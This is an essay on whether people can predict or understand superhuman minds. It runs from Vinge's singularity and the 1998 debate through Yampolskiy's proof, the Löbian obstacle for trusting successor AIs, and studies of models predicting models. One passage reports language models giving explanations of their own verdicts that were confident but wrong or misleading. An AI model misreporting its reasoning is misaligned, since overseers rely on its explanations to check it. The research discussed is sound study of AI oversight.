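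Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, pointed out that every prediction has an observer, who estimates particular quantities for a particular time ahead. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because it implied an observer and a position that keeps moving. He thought most people had already reached their horizon, because they had no useful model of the civilisation around them, but he expected that research organisations might do better. On this view, calling the economy unpredictable is incomplete without saying which quantity is meant and who is trying to predict it.

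Michael Lorrey took the idea further in the September debate. He argued that approaching the singularity would make people more intelligent, so they would see further as they advanced. He concluded that the singularity is always in the future and that nobody will ever reach it. Sandberg (2000) later took a more moderate view in *Re: Incomplete Singularity*. He thought a singularity would make things unknowable for people too far away from it, and that the horizon would keep receding, although the distances in time would be very short for people close to it.

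Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" reminded him of past technological horizons, which the human mind had been flexible enough to accommodate. He expected a change on the scale of the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

He also doubted that the traveller would remain the same person. Besides his comparison with an embryo, he mentioned the distributed computer systems that engineers were then designing, in which processes are highly changeable. If some of those processes had the power of a human mind or more, he wrote, it would be hard to see the result as "us" simply moving on to better things. This is a good reply to Lorrey, because if the being that finally sees over the horizon isn't me, what it sees doesn't improve my forecast. In any case, the unpredictability claim is about what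 people who live before superhuman intelligence can predict.

Sandberg has since used the physical metaphor as Altman did, to mean a point of no return. In *A somewhat delayed annual review* (2026), he wrote that "we passed the event horizon in 2025". He meant that AI had become too useful, and the forces that might have regulated it too weak, for the world to turn back. If the world can't turn back, the future has become more predictable in that respect. Sandberg went on to make forecasts, including a 10% probability of doom.

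### The strong version and Vinge's restatement

In his 2007 classification, Yudkowsky gave the event-horizon school a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so improving on human intelligence will make the future different in kind and far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future would be "absolutely unpredictable", because you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess at the level of IBM's computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. Yudkowsky noted that this contradicts the strong claims of the other two schools, such as the claim that people can use smooth trends to predict when new technologies will arrive. The strong claim also goes well beyond the chess example, which only shows that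 a detail, the next move, is unpredictable.

Vinge's 1998 restatement is close to the core claim. He called the new progress only "less understandable" than past advances, replacing an absolute claim about knowledge with a comparative claim about understanding. An accurate forecast of the economy would not refute it, as long as people understood the economy's advances less well than they had understood, say, the steam engine.

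Vinge said that a "level-headed" picture of superhuman minds had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. In this picture, the self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a human's but draw on vastly more unconscious processing, so that the mind resembled a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Intuitively, he still favoured the strong version.

In practice, Vinge treated some post-human outcomes as likelier than others. With his replies he included a short essay from 1996, in which he wrote that the post-human era was in a sense "beyond human knowing" but, in the next sentence, that the past gave hints of it. Many people feared that superhuman minds would treat humans as humans treat animals. Vinge thought that bacteria, which swap genes, and business corporations were much better models of how those minds would compete with one another, because in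 both cases the losers' knowledge can survive and contribute to later solutions. He was judging one kind of post-human economy likelier than another. Even in the 1993 essay, he had discussed how to obtain "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world", which is possible only if some outcomes are likelier than others.

By 7 September, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found little to object to in the new wording. But nine days later, Vinge wrote that his two points left the form of the post-human world entirely unspecified, and Hanson gave up on the focused debate he had wanted. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." This summary is a little unfair because it leaves out the claim about understanding. But Hanson was right that Vinge had separated his concept from his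 opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come. Those opinions largely determine how bad a twenty-year forecast would be.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which restored prediction to the claim and kept it comparative. Together, the 1998 and 2005 wordings make two coherent claims about the future economy, that people will forecast it less accurately than earlier economies and that they will understand it less well even where their forecasts succeed. Either could be true without the other. Even after both restatements, Brand, in *Vernor Vinge*, used the absolute word, summarising a later talk as a prediction of a transformation so profound that its other side is "unknowable". That claim is self-contradictory if it means that every outcome is equally likely. It is coherent if it means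 that no evidence could ever help, but nobody in the 1998 exchange showed that this was true of anything broader than the details.

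## Whether a less capable mind can predict a more capable one

Yudkowsky's chess example has a short argument behind it. Take a novice and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

1. Suppose the novice could always predict the move Deep Blue would make, whatever the position.
2. She could then make that move herself whenever the position came up in her own games.
3. Anyone who always makes Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue.
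4. The novice does not play as well as Deep Blue.
5. So she cannot always predict its moves.

The general rule is Vinge's principle. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, limits the rule to domains too complicated for perfect play and to cases where the weaker agent has no help from a machine.

The argument shows that the novice's predictions fail in some positions, but not in how many. A player who could predict 19 of every 20 of Deep Blue's moves would have only a 13% chance (0.95^40) of matching all its moves in a 40-move game, and one bad miss can lose the game. So a player can predict Deep Blue very well and still be weaker. Deep Blue's strength also makes some of its moves easy to predict. If the novice sees that it has only one way to escape checkmate, she can be sure that Deep Blue will play it.

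Exact prediction also fails when the predictor is more capable than the person it predicts. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) used the chess engine Stockfish to predict the moves of people who play far worse than it does. The strongest versions of Stockfish were the best predictors of players at almost every level, which suggests that skill helps. But every version predicted weak players less accurately than strong ones. Predicting a weak player exactly requires predicting their mistakes, which takes knowledge of the player as well as of chess.

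### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extended the argument from chess to superintelligence, which he defined as a system smarter than any person. He defined unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition no person is that smart, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

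Being able to predict a superintelligence's decisions implies being able to make them only if the person predicts unaided and in time to act. A novice could predict Deep Blue's next move perfectly by reading it off the screen of a second Deep Blue. Being able to make the same decisions implies being as smart only if the predictions cover nearly everything the superintelligence does. Someone who could foresee all its chess moves would be its equal at chess, but possibly at nothing else. The proof therefore rules out complete, unaided prediction of a superior mind, but it doesn't rule out predicting any number of particular decisions.

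Yampolskiy accepted that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. But he concluded that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That conclusion also requires the premise that some unforeseen actions will be dangerous. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they could ensure it would be legal. A guarantee of safety would likewise have to cover a class of actions without listing each one. Such a guarantee may be very hard to get for an AI acting in the world, where no rulebook defines which actions are safe, but Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show that it is impossible.

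### Working it out by hand

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could do Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person examining one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than 1,100 years to predict its next move.

The reader is right that a person could in principle do everything Deep Blue does. But someone with 1,100 years for each move would also play as well as Deep Blue, so the objection doesn't refute the argument. It does show that Vinge's principle compares minds with fixed resources, and people can add to theirs. Developers can predict exactly what a program will do by running a copy in a simulated situation, if the copy receives the same inputs as the original, including any random numbers. Matching the inputs is easy for a chess program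 but nearly impossible for a program that will deal with thousands of people over several years.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gave tic-tac-toe as a game in which a superior intelligence gains nothing, because anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw. But he warned that every game takes place inside a much more complicated world, and a machine that found a way onto the internet might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. He also pointed out that an agent can be unpredictable without being more capable, if it searches among options that people have trouble exploring. So a run of surprising moves is not, by itself, evidence of a superior mind.

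### Two opponents with the same forecast

Yudkowsky imagined a second opponent to distinguish precisely between clever surprises and stupid ones. For every position, the novice writes down the probability she gives to each move Deep Blue might make. A computer then plays by choosing moves at random with those probabilities.

Her forecast of the next move is now the same for both opponents, but her forecast of the winner differs. Deep Blue will easily beat her, whereas she should usually beat the random player, because she always plays the best move she can find and the random player plays that move only some of the time.

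Suppose a chess player predicting Deep Blue's moves gives a 5% chance, on each turn, to moves that look like terrible blunders. An opponent that picks its moves at random according to her probabilities will make about two such moves in 40, and most will be as bad as they look. Deep Blue may also play a move that she took for a blunder, but only because its search rated that move above all the others, including the one she liked best, so she has probably missed something. An apparent blunder should therefore raise her estimate of her chances against the random player and lower it against Deep Blue.

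A forecaster with unlimited computing power who assigned two opponents the same move probabilities in every position would have to give them the same chance of winning. To get each opponent's chance, the forecaster would multiply together the probabilities of all the moves in each possible game, including the novice's, then add up the results for the games that the opponent wins, and the total would be the same for both.

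The novice can't do the sum, because about 30 legal moves at each of 80 turns make roughly 10¹¹⁸ possible games. She believes that Deep Blue will win because she knows its record and something of its design. This belief contradicts her forecasts of its moves, but she lacks the computing power to discover the contradiction. With more computing power, she would find that some of the moves she considers blunders win, and she would raise the probability she gives to Deep Blue playing them.

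*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this kind of ignorance with a box containing an elaborate machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone might know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out would take too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this person's uncertainty, because it assumes that people know everything that follows from their beliefs.

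Vingean uncertainty is the state of mind of a novice playing chess against Deep Blue. The stronger she thinks it is, the less she trusts her guesses about its moves and the more confident she becomes that it will win.

### What a forecast of the result requires

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky described a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He could not say whether the car would turn left or right at any junction, but he could predict confidently that it would reach the airport. For that he needed to know that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan a route, and knew the city. The last condition depends on the city as well as the driver, and the same driver might be unable to find the way in Cairo.

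A commenter on the essay saw nothing remarkable in this and compared it to a thermostat. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for the indefinite future, even though nobody can say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather. The comparison seems right, and it makes the forecast less mysterious. It also makes it easier to see how the forecast can go wrong. Somebody might change the setting, or open the windows in January when the heater isn't powerful enough to cope. A superior mind can also face opposition it may not be able to overcome. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, knowing that both want to win does not help anyone predict the winner.

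A forecast of the result is also no more detailed than the goal. "Black wins" is true of an enormous number of final positions. In chess this hardly matters, because only the result counts. But someone who is certain that a machine will cure a disease may have no idea what else it will do along the way. Yampolskiy thought that most paths to any desirable state of the world were undesirable and unsafe.

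### When the goal is uncertain

Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 70% chance that the driver is heading for the airport and a 30% chance that it's the railway station. If the driver reaches his destination 99% of the time, the passenger can be 69% sure of ending up at the airport. If the driver always reached his destination, this would rise only to 70%.

Greater capability makes an agent's results easier to predict if people know its goal, but can make them harder to predict if they don't. When a weak agent has an unknown goal, people can still predict that the world will stay mostly the same. A powerful agent may change the world a great deal, in a direction nobody knows. Vinge's strongest statements are therefore much more plausible about a mind whose goals are unknown.

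Bostrom suggested in the 1998 exchange that people might predict a superintelligence's goals from the values of whoever builds it. A superintelligence could rearrange the world to suit its own values, so each plausible set of values would correspond to an "attractor", a state containing as much as possible of what the superintelligence valued. A fairly small number of hypotheses might then cover most of the likely futures. Yampolskiy quotes this proposal.

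The weak point is the assumption that builders will get the values they intend. People already misjudge much simpler cases. *Neural Transparency* (2025) asked participants to predict a chatbot's traits from their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how it behaves. Their predictions correlated with the traits the researchers measured inside the model, but participants overestimated desirable traits and underestimated how sycophantic the chatbot would be.

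Watching a machine may not be enough to predict it either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who knows only the machine's past behaviour and its consequences. For example, an AI might prescribe a drug whenever a certain blood marker is high. Its prescriptions would look the same whether it took the marker to be a cause of the disease or only a sign of it. If another treatment then lowers the marker without affecting the disease, the AI will stop prescribing if it thinks the marker is a cause and continue if it thinks the marker is only a sign, and the observer can't tell in advance which it will do.

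The paper calls a machine's behaviour in a new setting weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer can rule out a decision when some alternative is better under every internal model that fits the machine's past behaviour. A forecaster who doesn't know the machine's goal can similarly look for results that many different goals would produce, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence.

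### Trusting a more capable successor

The problem comes back when a machine designs a successor more capable than itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Soares and Fallenstein observed that the designer can't approve the successor by checking what it would do in every situation, because a designer that could do so would be at least as smart as the successor. It has to rely on more abstract reasoning, which they call Vingean reflection. They compare a military drone, which engineers could verify against certain rules of engagement using existing methods, with an artificial general that has to run an entire war and can invent its own strategies.

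A designer might use mathematical proof to approve a successor. Suppose the successor acts only after proving that the action is safe, and uses the same rules of proof as the designer. The designer would like to reason that these rules prove only true things, so any action the successor proves safe is safe. This argument would cover every future action without requiring the designer to predict any of them.

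Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and such a system becomes inconsistent if it adopts the general principle that whatever it proves is true. Soares and Fallenstein call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. A designer can prove that a weaker set of rules is sound, but then each generation has to reason with weaker rules than the last, even though it is meant to be more intelligent.

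By 2014, researchers had found partial solutions for toy models in formal logic and had started to extend them to agents that reason with probabilities. Real machines will presumably have to settle for high confidence instead of proof. Many of the same difficulties appeared in early probabilistic versions, which suggests that the obstacle is not just an artefact of the logic. This work made the question precise but did not provide a way to certify an actual successor.

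### Experiments on people and language models

The closest thing to a direct test of the chess argument involved AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play far better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the program's internal workings for ideas missing from human games and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to find the best move in each position, and a move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations before trying a new set of positions.

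| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before studying | Matched AlphaZero after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster saw only 12 to 16 positions at each stage, and no control group attempted both sets without the lesson, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The researchers also chose positions where AlphaZero's play differed from human play, so the grandmasters would surely have matched more of its moves in ordinary games. Still, the result fits the argument, because the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero by learning some of its chess.

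A system can also be both very complicated and easy to predict. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Without any explanation of the algorithm, participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They were most accurate when the algorithm used a single, coherent, familiar concept and applied it much as they would. If any of these conditions failed, they did little better than chance. Some of the algorithms they predicted well ran on large language models, while some they predicted poorly did little more than count words.

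Participants evidently predicted what an algorithm would do by applying its concept themselves, without knowing anything about how it worked. This is encouraging for predicting weak superhumanity, since a fast human-like mind would use human concepts, but less so for strong superhumanity, whose concepts might not be familiar to anyone.

Other researchers have had language models predict the behaviour of language models, sometimes stronger ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 mini, predict the answers of 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and some of the predictors themselves. Each predictor saw one case, such as a description of a patient, and the verdict of the model it was predicting. It then guessed that model's verdict on a similar case, which usually differed in one or two details. Letting the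 predictors read the model's own explanation of its first verdict removed between 11% and 37% of their errors.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a more discouraging result with open-ended prompts that had produced odd behaviour or mistakes. Five models, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the behaviour of two Qwen models no better when given the Qwen models' explanations. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

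Equal capability doesn't guarantee accurate prediction either. In one test in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), language models tried to predict their own behaviour after seeing the exact items used to measure it. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.37 for predictions made by averaging the behaviour of the other models.

Yampolskiy suggested estimating surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence between predictor and agent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found nearly the opposite. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment would turn out. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, bets and decisions.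 A simple statistical model then inferred a single number, the language model's degree of belief, from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable language models, these predictions put outputs in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The weaker models were much harder to predict because their answers depended more on how the question was worded. A capable model that assigns an event a 40% chance will usually take a bet that is worth taking if the chance is above 33%, and refuse one that is worth taking only if the chance is above 50%.

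The statistical model could not have worked out who the werewolf was. It could predict what the language model would do only after getting that model's belief from its answers. This is a small-scale example of Vingean uncertainty, since an observer can be very bad at the difficult part of the thinking and still predict the decisions that follow from it. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb does not account for capable agents often being more consistent.

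Predicting an agent's results also depends on judging how capable it is. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether language models could judge this from easy problems alone. The judges compared how a new model and models from the previous half-year had solved problems that they all got right. The researchers then used these comparisons to estimate how well the new model would do on harder problems. Across 16 new models, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was average for the older group. The error was no larger for new models that were further ahead of the best older one.

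The method failed badly when the researchers applied it to models from early 2025, using models from late 2024 for comparison. Five of the new models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 points, compared with a typical error of about half a point in the main test. Hiding the reasoning from the judges cut the squared error by only about half, so the extra text explained just part of the failure. Although the judges could cope with models that were much better than their predecessors, they failed when models had improved in a new way.

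## Whether people could understand a superhuman mind

Vinge's 1998 restatement was more about understanding than prediction, and he usually supported it by comparing people with animals. In a 1997 interview with the artist Natasha Vita-More, which Max More reprinted after Vinge's death, he imagined bringing Mark Twain to the present in a time machine. He thought someone could explain the modern world to Twain in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same lessons "would remain permanently clueless". Past technical progress has produced changes that could be explained to someone like Twain, but Vinge expected people to understand the world after the singularity no better than the goldfish would understand ours.

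He compared us to different animals on different occasions. He told the magazine *Reason* that events after the singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", and in the 1998 debate he suggested a chimpanzee as an alternative to the goldfish. The choice of animal affects how much we could expect to understand. A chimpanzee in a zoo learns which keeper brings the food and when, so if superhuman minds were as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, we might still grasp a little of what they were doing.

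Vinge also set a low standard for Twain's understanding. After two days of lessons, Twain would know what computers and antibiotics were for, but he couldn't design a microchip, and neither could most people in 1997. By that standard, we could understand the world of superhuman minds if they gave us a rough outline of it.

### One scale or a threshold

The comparison with goldfish assumes that minds lie on a single scale of intelligence, and that no mind can understand another far above it. Hanson rejected this premise in his 1998 commentary. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of understanding anything abstract. A goldfish presumably doesn't understand other goldfish either, although they are no more intelligent than it is, so its failure to understand people need not result from the gap in intelligence.

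Hanson proposed that the ability to understand other minds depends on crossing a threshold rather than on a mind's place on a scale. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and restricted ones. Humans became general in this sense when they acquired language. After that, he argued, how well one mind understands another depends mainly on how much it knows about minds. Superhuman minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. People had already learned a great deal about quantum computers, for example, after only a few years of serious work.

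In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) also set out how much Vinge's picture requires. The sciences of mind can already describe a "zoo of possible minds", most of which nobody has built. The world would have to start producing creatures that those sciences could not describe before it had built many of the minds they can, and these creatures would have to be the ones that mattered. Hanson thought this unlikely, but admitted that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality of human language and computation abilities".

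The admission is fair, because a threshold between goldfish and people doesn't rule out a second one above people. Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. One of his reasons was that higher technologies might allow "styles of cognition" radically different from ours, which Hanson granted was possible.

### The argument from universal computation

Damien Sullivan gave a reason to think there is no second threshold. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any calculation that any other machine of its kind could, given the right instructions and enough time and memory. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, such a machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same instructions, so people are universal in this sense too.

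Sullivan inferred that a superhuman mind would differ from ours in speed and memory, as a Pentium chip differs from the much older 8086, and not in kind, as any computer differs from a wristwatch. He thought it incoherent to rely on the Church–Turing thesis to show that machines can think, and then to suppose that a thinking machine could do something no computer can. He imagined a mind born with all of humanity's hardest theorems wired in, so that they seemed as obvious to it as counting does to us. It would start much further along than we did, but a broad-minded person might still be able to understand the truths it went on to find, "given time and data".

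This answers the worry about a second threshold better than Hanson did, since a universal machine can carry out any procedure that another computer can. But someone can carry out a procedure without understanding it. Searle, one of the critics of machine intelligence whom Vinge cited in 1993, imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle was arguing against the idea that computers understand what they process. Many philosophers reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but even they agree that the man himself doesn't. In the same way, a clerk who worked through a superhuman mind's program by hand could reproduce all its thoughts without understanding any of them.

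### Memory, time and missing concepts

Sullivan made an exception for "ideas we don't have the memory to hold the parts of". This exception could cover a great deal, because people can think about only a handful of things at once. They can store the rest on paper, but nobody understands a thousand interacting parts by looking up each one in turn.

Whether people can follow an explanation depends on whether its parts can be summarized well. An engineer designing an aircraft's wing needs to know the engine's weight and thrust, but can ignore the shape of its turbine blades. If the wing's safety depended on every detail of every blade, no summary would be enough, and the engineer would have to keep both designs in mind at once. A very long explanation can therefore be easier to follow than a much shorter one in which everything depends on everything else.

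The same condition applies to groups of people. Hanson argued that individuals may have limits on the complexity they can handle but that humanity as a whole does not, because groups already understand things that no member does. Sullivan had heard people say that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. A mathematical example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred authors proved it over several decades, in more than 10,000 pages.

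But in such a group, each person understands a part and trusts the others about the rest. A group can build an aircraft this way, but it might not be able to judge a superhuman mind's plan if the danger lay in an interaction between parts that nobody had thought to study together. Humanity also has a limited number of people and working hours, so Hanson's claim that it has no limit is too strong.

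Borretti, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, expects AI to take mathematics so far that nobody could get from the basics to the frontier in one lifetime, even in a narrow specialty. But Borretti also expects AIs to teach better than people do, and good teaching shortens the time it takes to learn. Calculus was at the frontier of mathematics in the 1670s, and Sullivan learned it at 13 without feeling particularly gifted. Nobody knows whether explanations will improve fast enough for people to keep up as the frontier advances.

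In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if the mind's ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. Neither time nor teaching would remove this obstacle. Monkeys can understand things that rats cannot, and people can understand things that monkeys cannot. McGinn thought that because people also evolved, they should expect limits of their own.

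McGinn's main example was the link between the brain and consciousness. We are aware of our experiences through introspection, but not of the brain processes behind them. We can study the brain by observing it, but we never find an experience there. He argued that no concept we could form from either source would connect the two. He didn't think the connection was miraculous, and he allowed that a different sort of mind might understand it. If he was right, Hanson was wrong to think that a superhuman mind could explain any new concept to us.

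The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. Monkeys are therefore not an example of a mind that understands a question but can never understand the answer. This seems a good reply to McGinn's example. It is less reassuring about superhuman minds, which might think about questions we can't ask, and we couldn't tell which ones we were missing. Sullivan added, as a corollary to his own thesis, that he might never know if he was wrong.

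### A familiar mind with unfamiliar intuition

The goldfish comparison fits badly with the "level-headed" picture that Vinge had come to take seriously by 1998, in which a superhuman's self-aware part is no deeper than a person's. He drew on Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as many simpler agents working together. In Vinge's version, the top agent would make decisions much as a person does, but the society of agents beneath it would be far more complicated than ours.

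Sullivan thought superhuman minds already existed. He wrote that the head of a large company makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of work that others have done. People can talk to a chief executive and follow the reasons the executive gives.

People could presumably talk to Vinge's superhuman, whereas a goldfish can't talk to us. But the superhuman might often be unable to give a better reason for a judgement than that it felt right, just as a person who recognises a friend's face can't say how the brain did it. Even an honest superhuman might be unable to explain its best ideas, because the part of its mind that answered our questions would not have produced them. We might then understand it about as well as it understood itself, and still be unable to check its judgement.

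### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to people

The experiment in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's chess is a small test of whether people can understand a superior mind's concepts. Each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying its play. All four were current or former world champions, so the ideas were presumably new to almost everyone else too.

AlphaZero doesn't use language, so Schut and colleagues looked for its ideas in its internal activity. They searched for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The grandmasters also had to learn the surviving patterns from examples, without any explanation in words.

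The players' improvement is evidence against the simple version of Vinge's goldfish comparison, in which a superior mind's ideas are out of reach merely because it is superior. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes the method as a search for concepts that are new "yet teachable". The researchers discarded whatever they couldn't teach to the weaker program, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary. Choosing the right move more often is also weak evidence of understanding, since a player can pick up a habit without being able to say why it works.

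Other studies of chess programs give mixed evidence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Some of our concepts are apparently useful enough for a very different mind to find them independently. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another program that plays at grandmaster level. Its test detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the program's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the program's strength. The program may have replaced the human ideas with better ones, or combined them in a form the test couldn't recognise.

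### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematics provided a harder case in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is about the distribution of the prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and that no human has read it through.

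Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical language. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the true length was 60,000. A mathematician who read ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to finish it.

The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics confirmed the proof the next day. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand such a document. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*,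 go further and argue that it isn't a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. That dispute is largely about the word "proof", and on either definition people now have a correct argument that they don't understand.

A person checking the proof would be much like Searle's man with his rulebook. They could use Lean's rules to check any step, and in principle every step, and still have no idea why the primes behave as they do.

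People may still come to understand Claude's proof. Mathematicians had had it for only ten days when McBurnett wrote, and it is long partly because Alpöge made no attempt to keep it short. He wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Landymore also mentions another mathematician who had worked on the hypothesis for over a decade and who released his own proposed proof, less than 1,000 pages long, soon after Alpöge's. If it is correct, people may learn why the hypothesis is true without reading Claude's proof.

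The mathematician Terence Tao had argued a few months earlier that his colleagues should put less effort into being the first to prove things and more into what he called "proof digestion". The last stage of digestion is to give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians have often done this with one another's work, and they may be able to do it with Claude's, perhaps with Claude's help. But a superhuman mind could produce first proofs faster than anyone could digest them.

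### Understanding in time

Mathematicians can wait twenty years for an answer about the primes because the primes won't change, but people dealing with a superhuman mind might not have that long. In 1998, a contributor to the Extropians list suggested that a superintelligence would be understandable in principle and eventually in detail, but that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time people had it. The contributor compared this to an old 8086 chip trying to crack codes that a much newer chip changed every day.

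Suppose a superhuman mind makes one important decision a day, and a team of experts needs a week to understand each one. After a year the team will have understood 52 decisions and fallen 313 behind. Seven teams could keep up if the decisions were independent, but the extra teams would help much less if understanding each decision required understanding the one before it.

Vinge could therefore be right about what living alongside superhuman minds would be like even if Hanson and Sullivan are right that people could understand any idea such minds had. In 2008 Vinge told Orban that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people became more intelligent during the transition. That would help only if they gained intelligence about as fast as the minds they were trying to follow.

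People might never learn what it is like to be a superhuman mind, however long they had. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that a complete scientific account of a bat would not tell us what it is like for the bat to find its way by echoes. Vinge thought a strongly superhuman mind might be able to merge with a copy of itself, and we may be just as unable to imagine what that is like. But this kind of ignorance has little to do with intelligence, since bats are less intelligent than we are. Biologists can explain how a bat catches a moth, which the bat cannot do, without knowing how echolocation feels.

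## What physics and mathematics rule out for any intelligence

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can be sure that Deep Blue won't move a bishop along a row, however little they understand of its play. In the 1998 exchange, Nielsen argued that people can know similar things about the real world. He was arguing against what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, the view that new technology will make possible everything the laws of physics allow, so prediction is pointless. He replied that nobody has yet worked out what those laws allow, and that people can learn a good deal about this without knowing what the technology will be.

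One of his examples came from Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, which implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has seen either happen, so both are very probably impossible, and a superhuman mind on Earth would have to wait at least six minutes for a reply from Mars.

Quantum mechanics also rules out a machine that can copy any unknown quantum state. Physicists proved this in 1982 using only facts known in the 1920s, so the limit had gone unnoticed for more than fifty years. Suppose a machine turns one particle in state 0 into two particles in state 0, and does the same for state 1. A particle can also be in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and quantum mechanics requires the machine to treat a superposition as the sum of its parts. Its output is then a superposition of "both 0" and "both 1", so measuring whether each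 particle is 0 or 1 will always give the same answer for both. With two true copies, the answers would differ half the time. The proof doesn't depend on how the machine works, so it also applies to machines that nobody has thought of.

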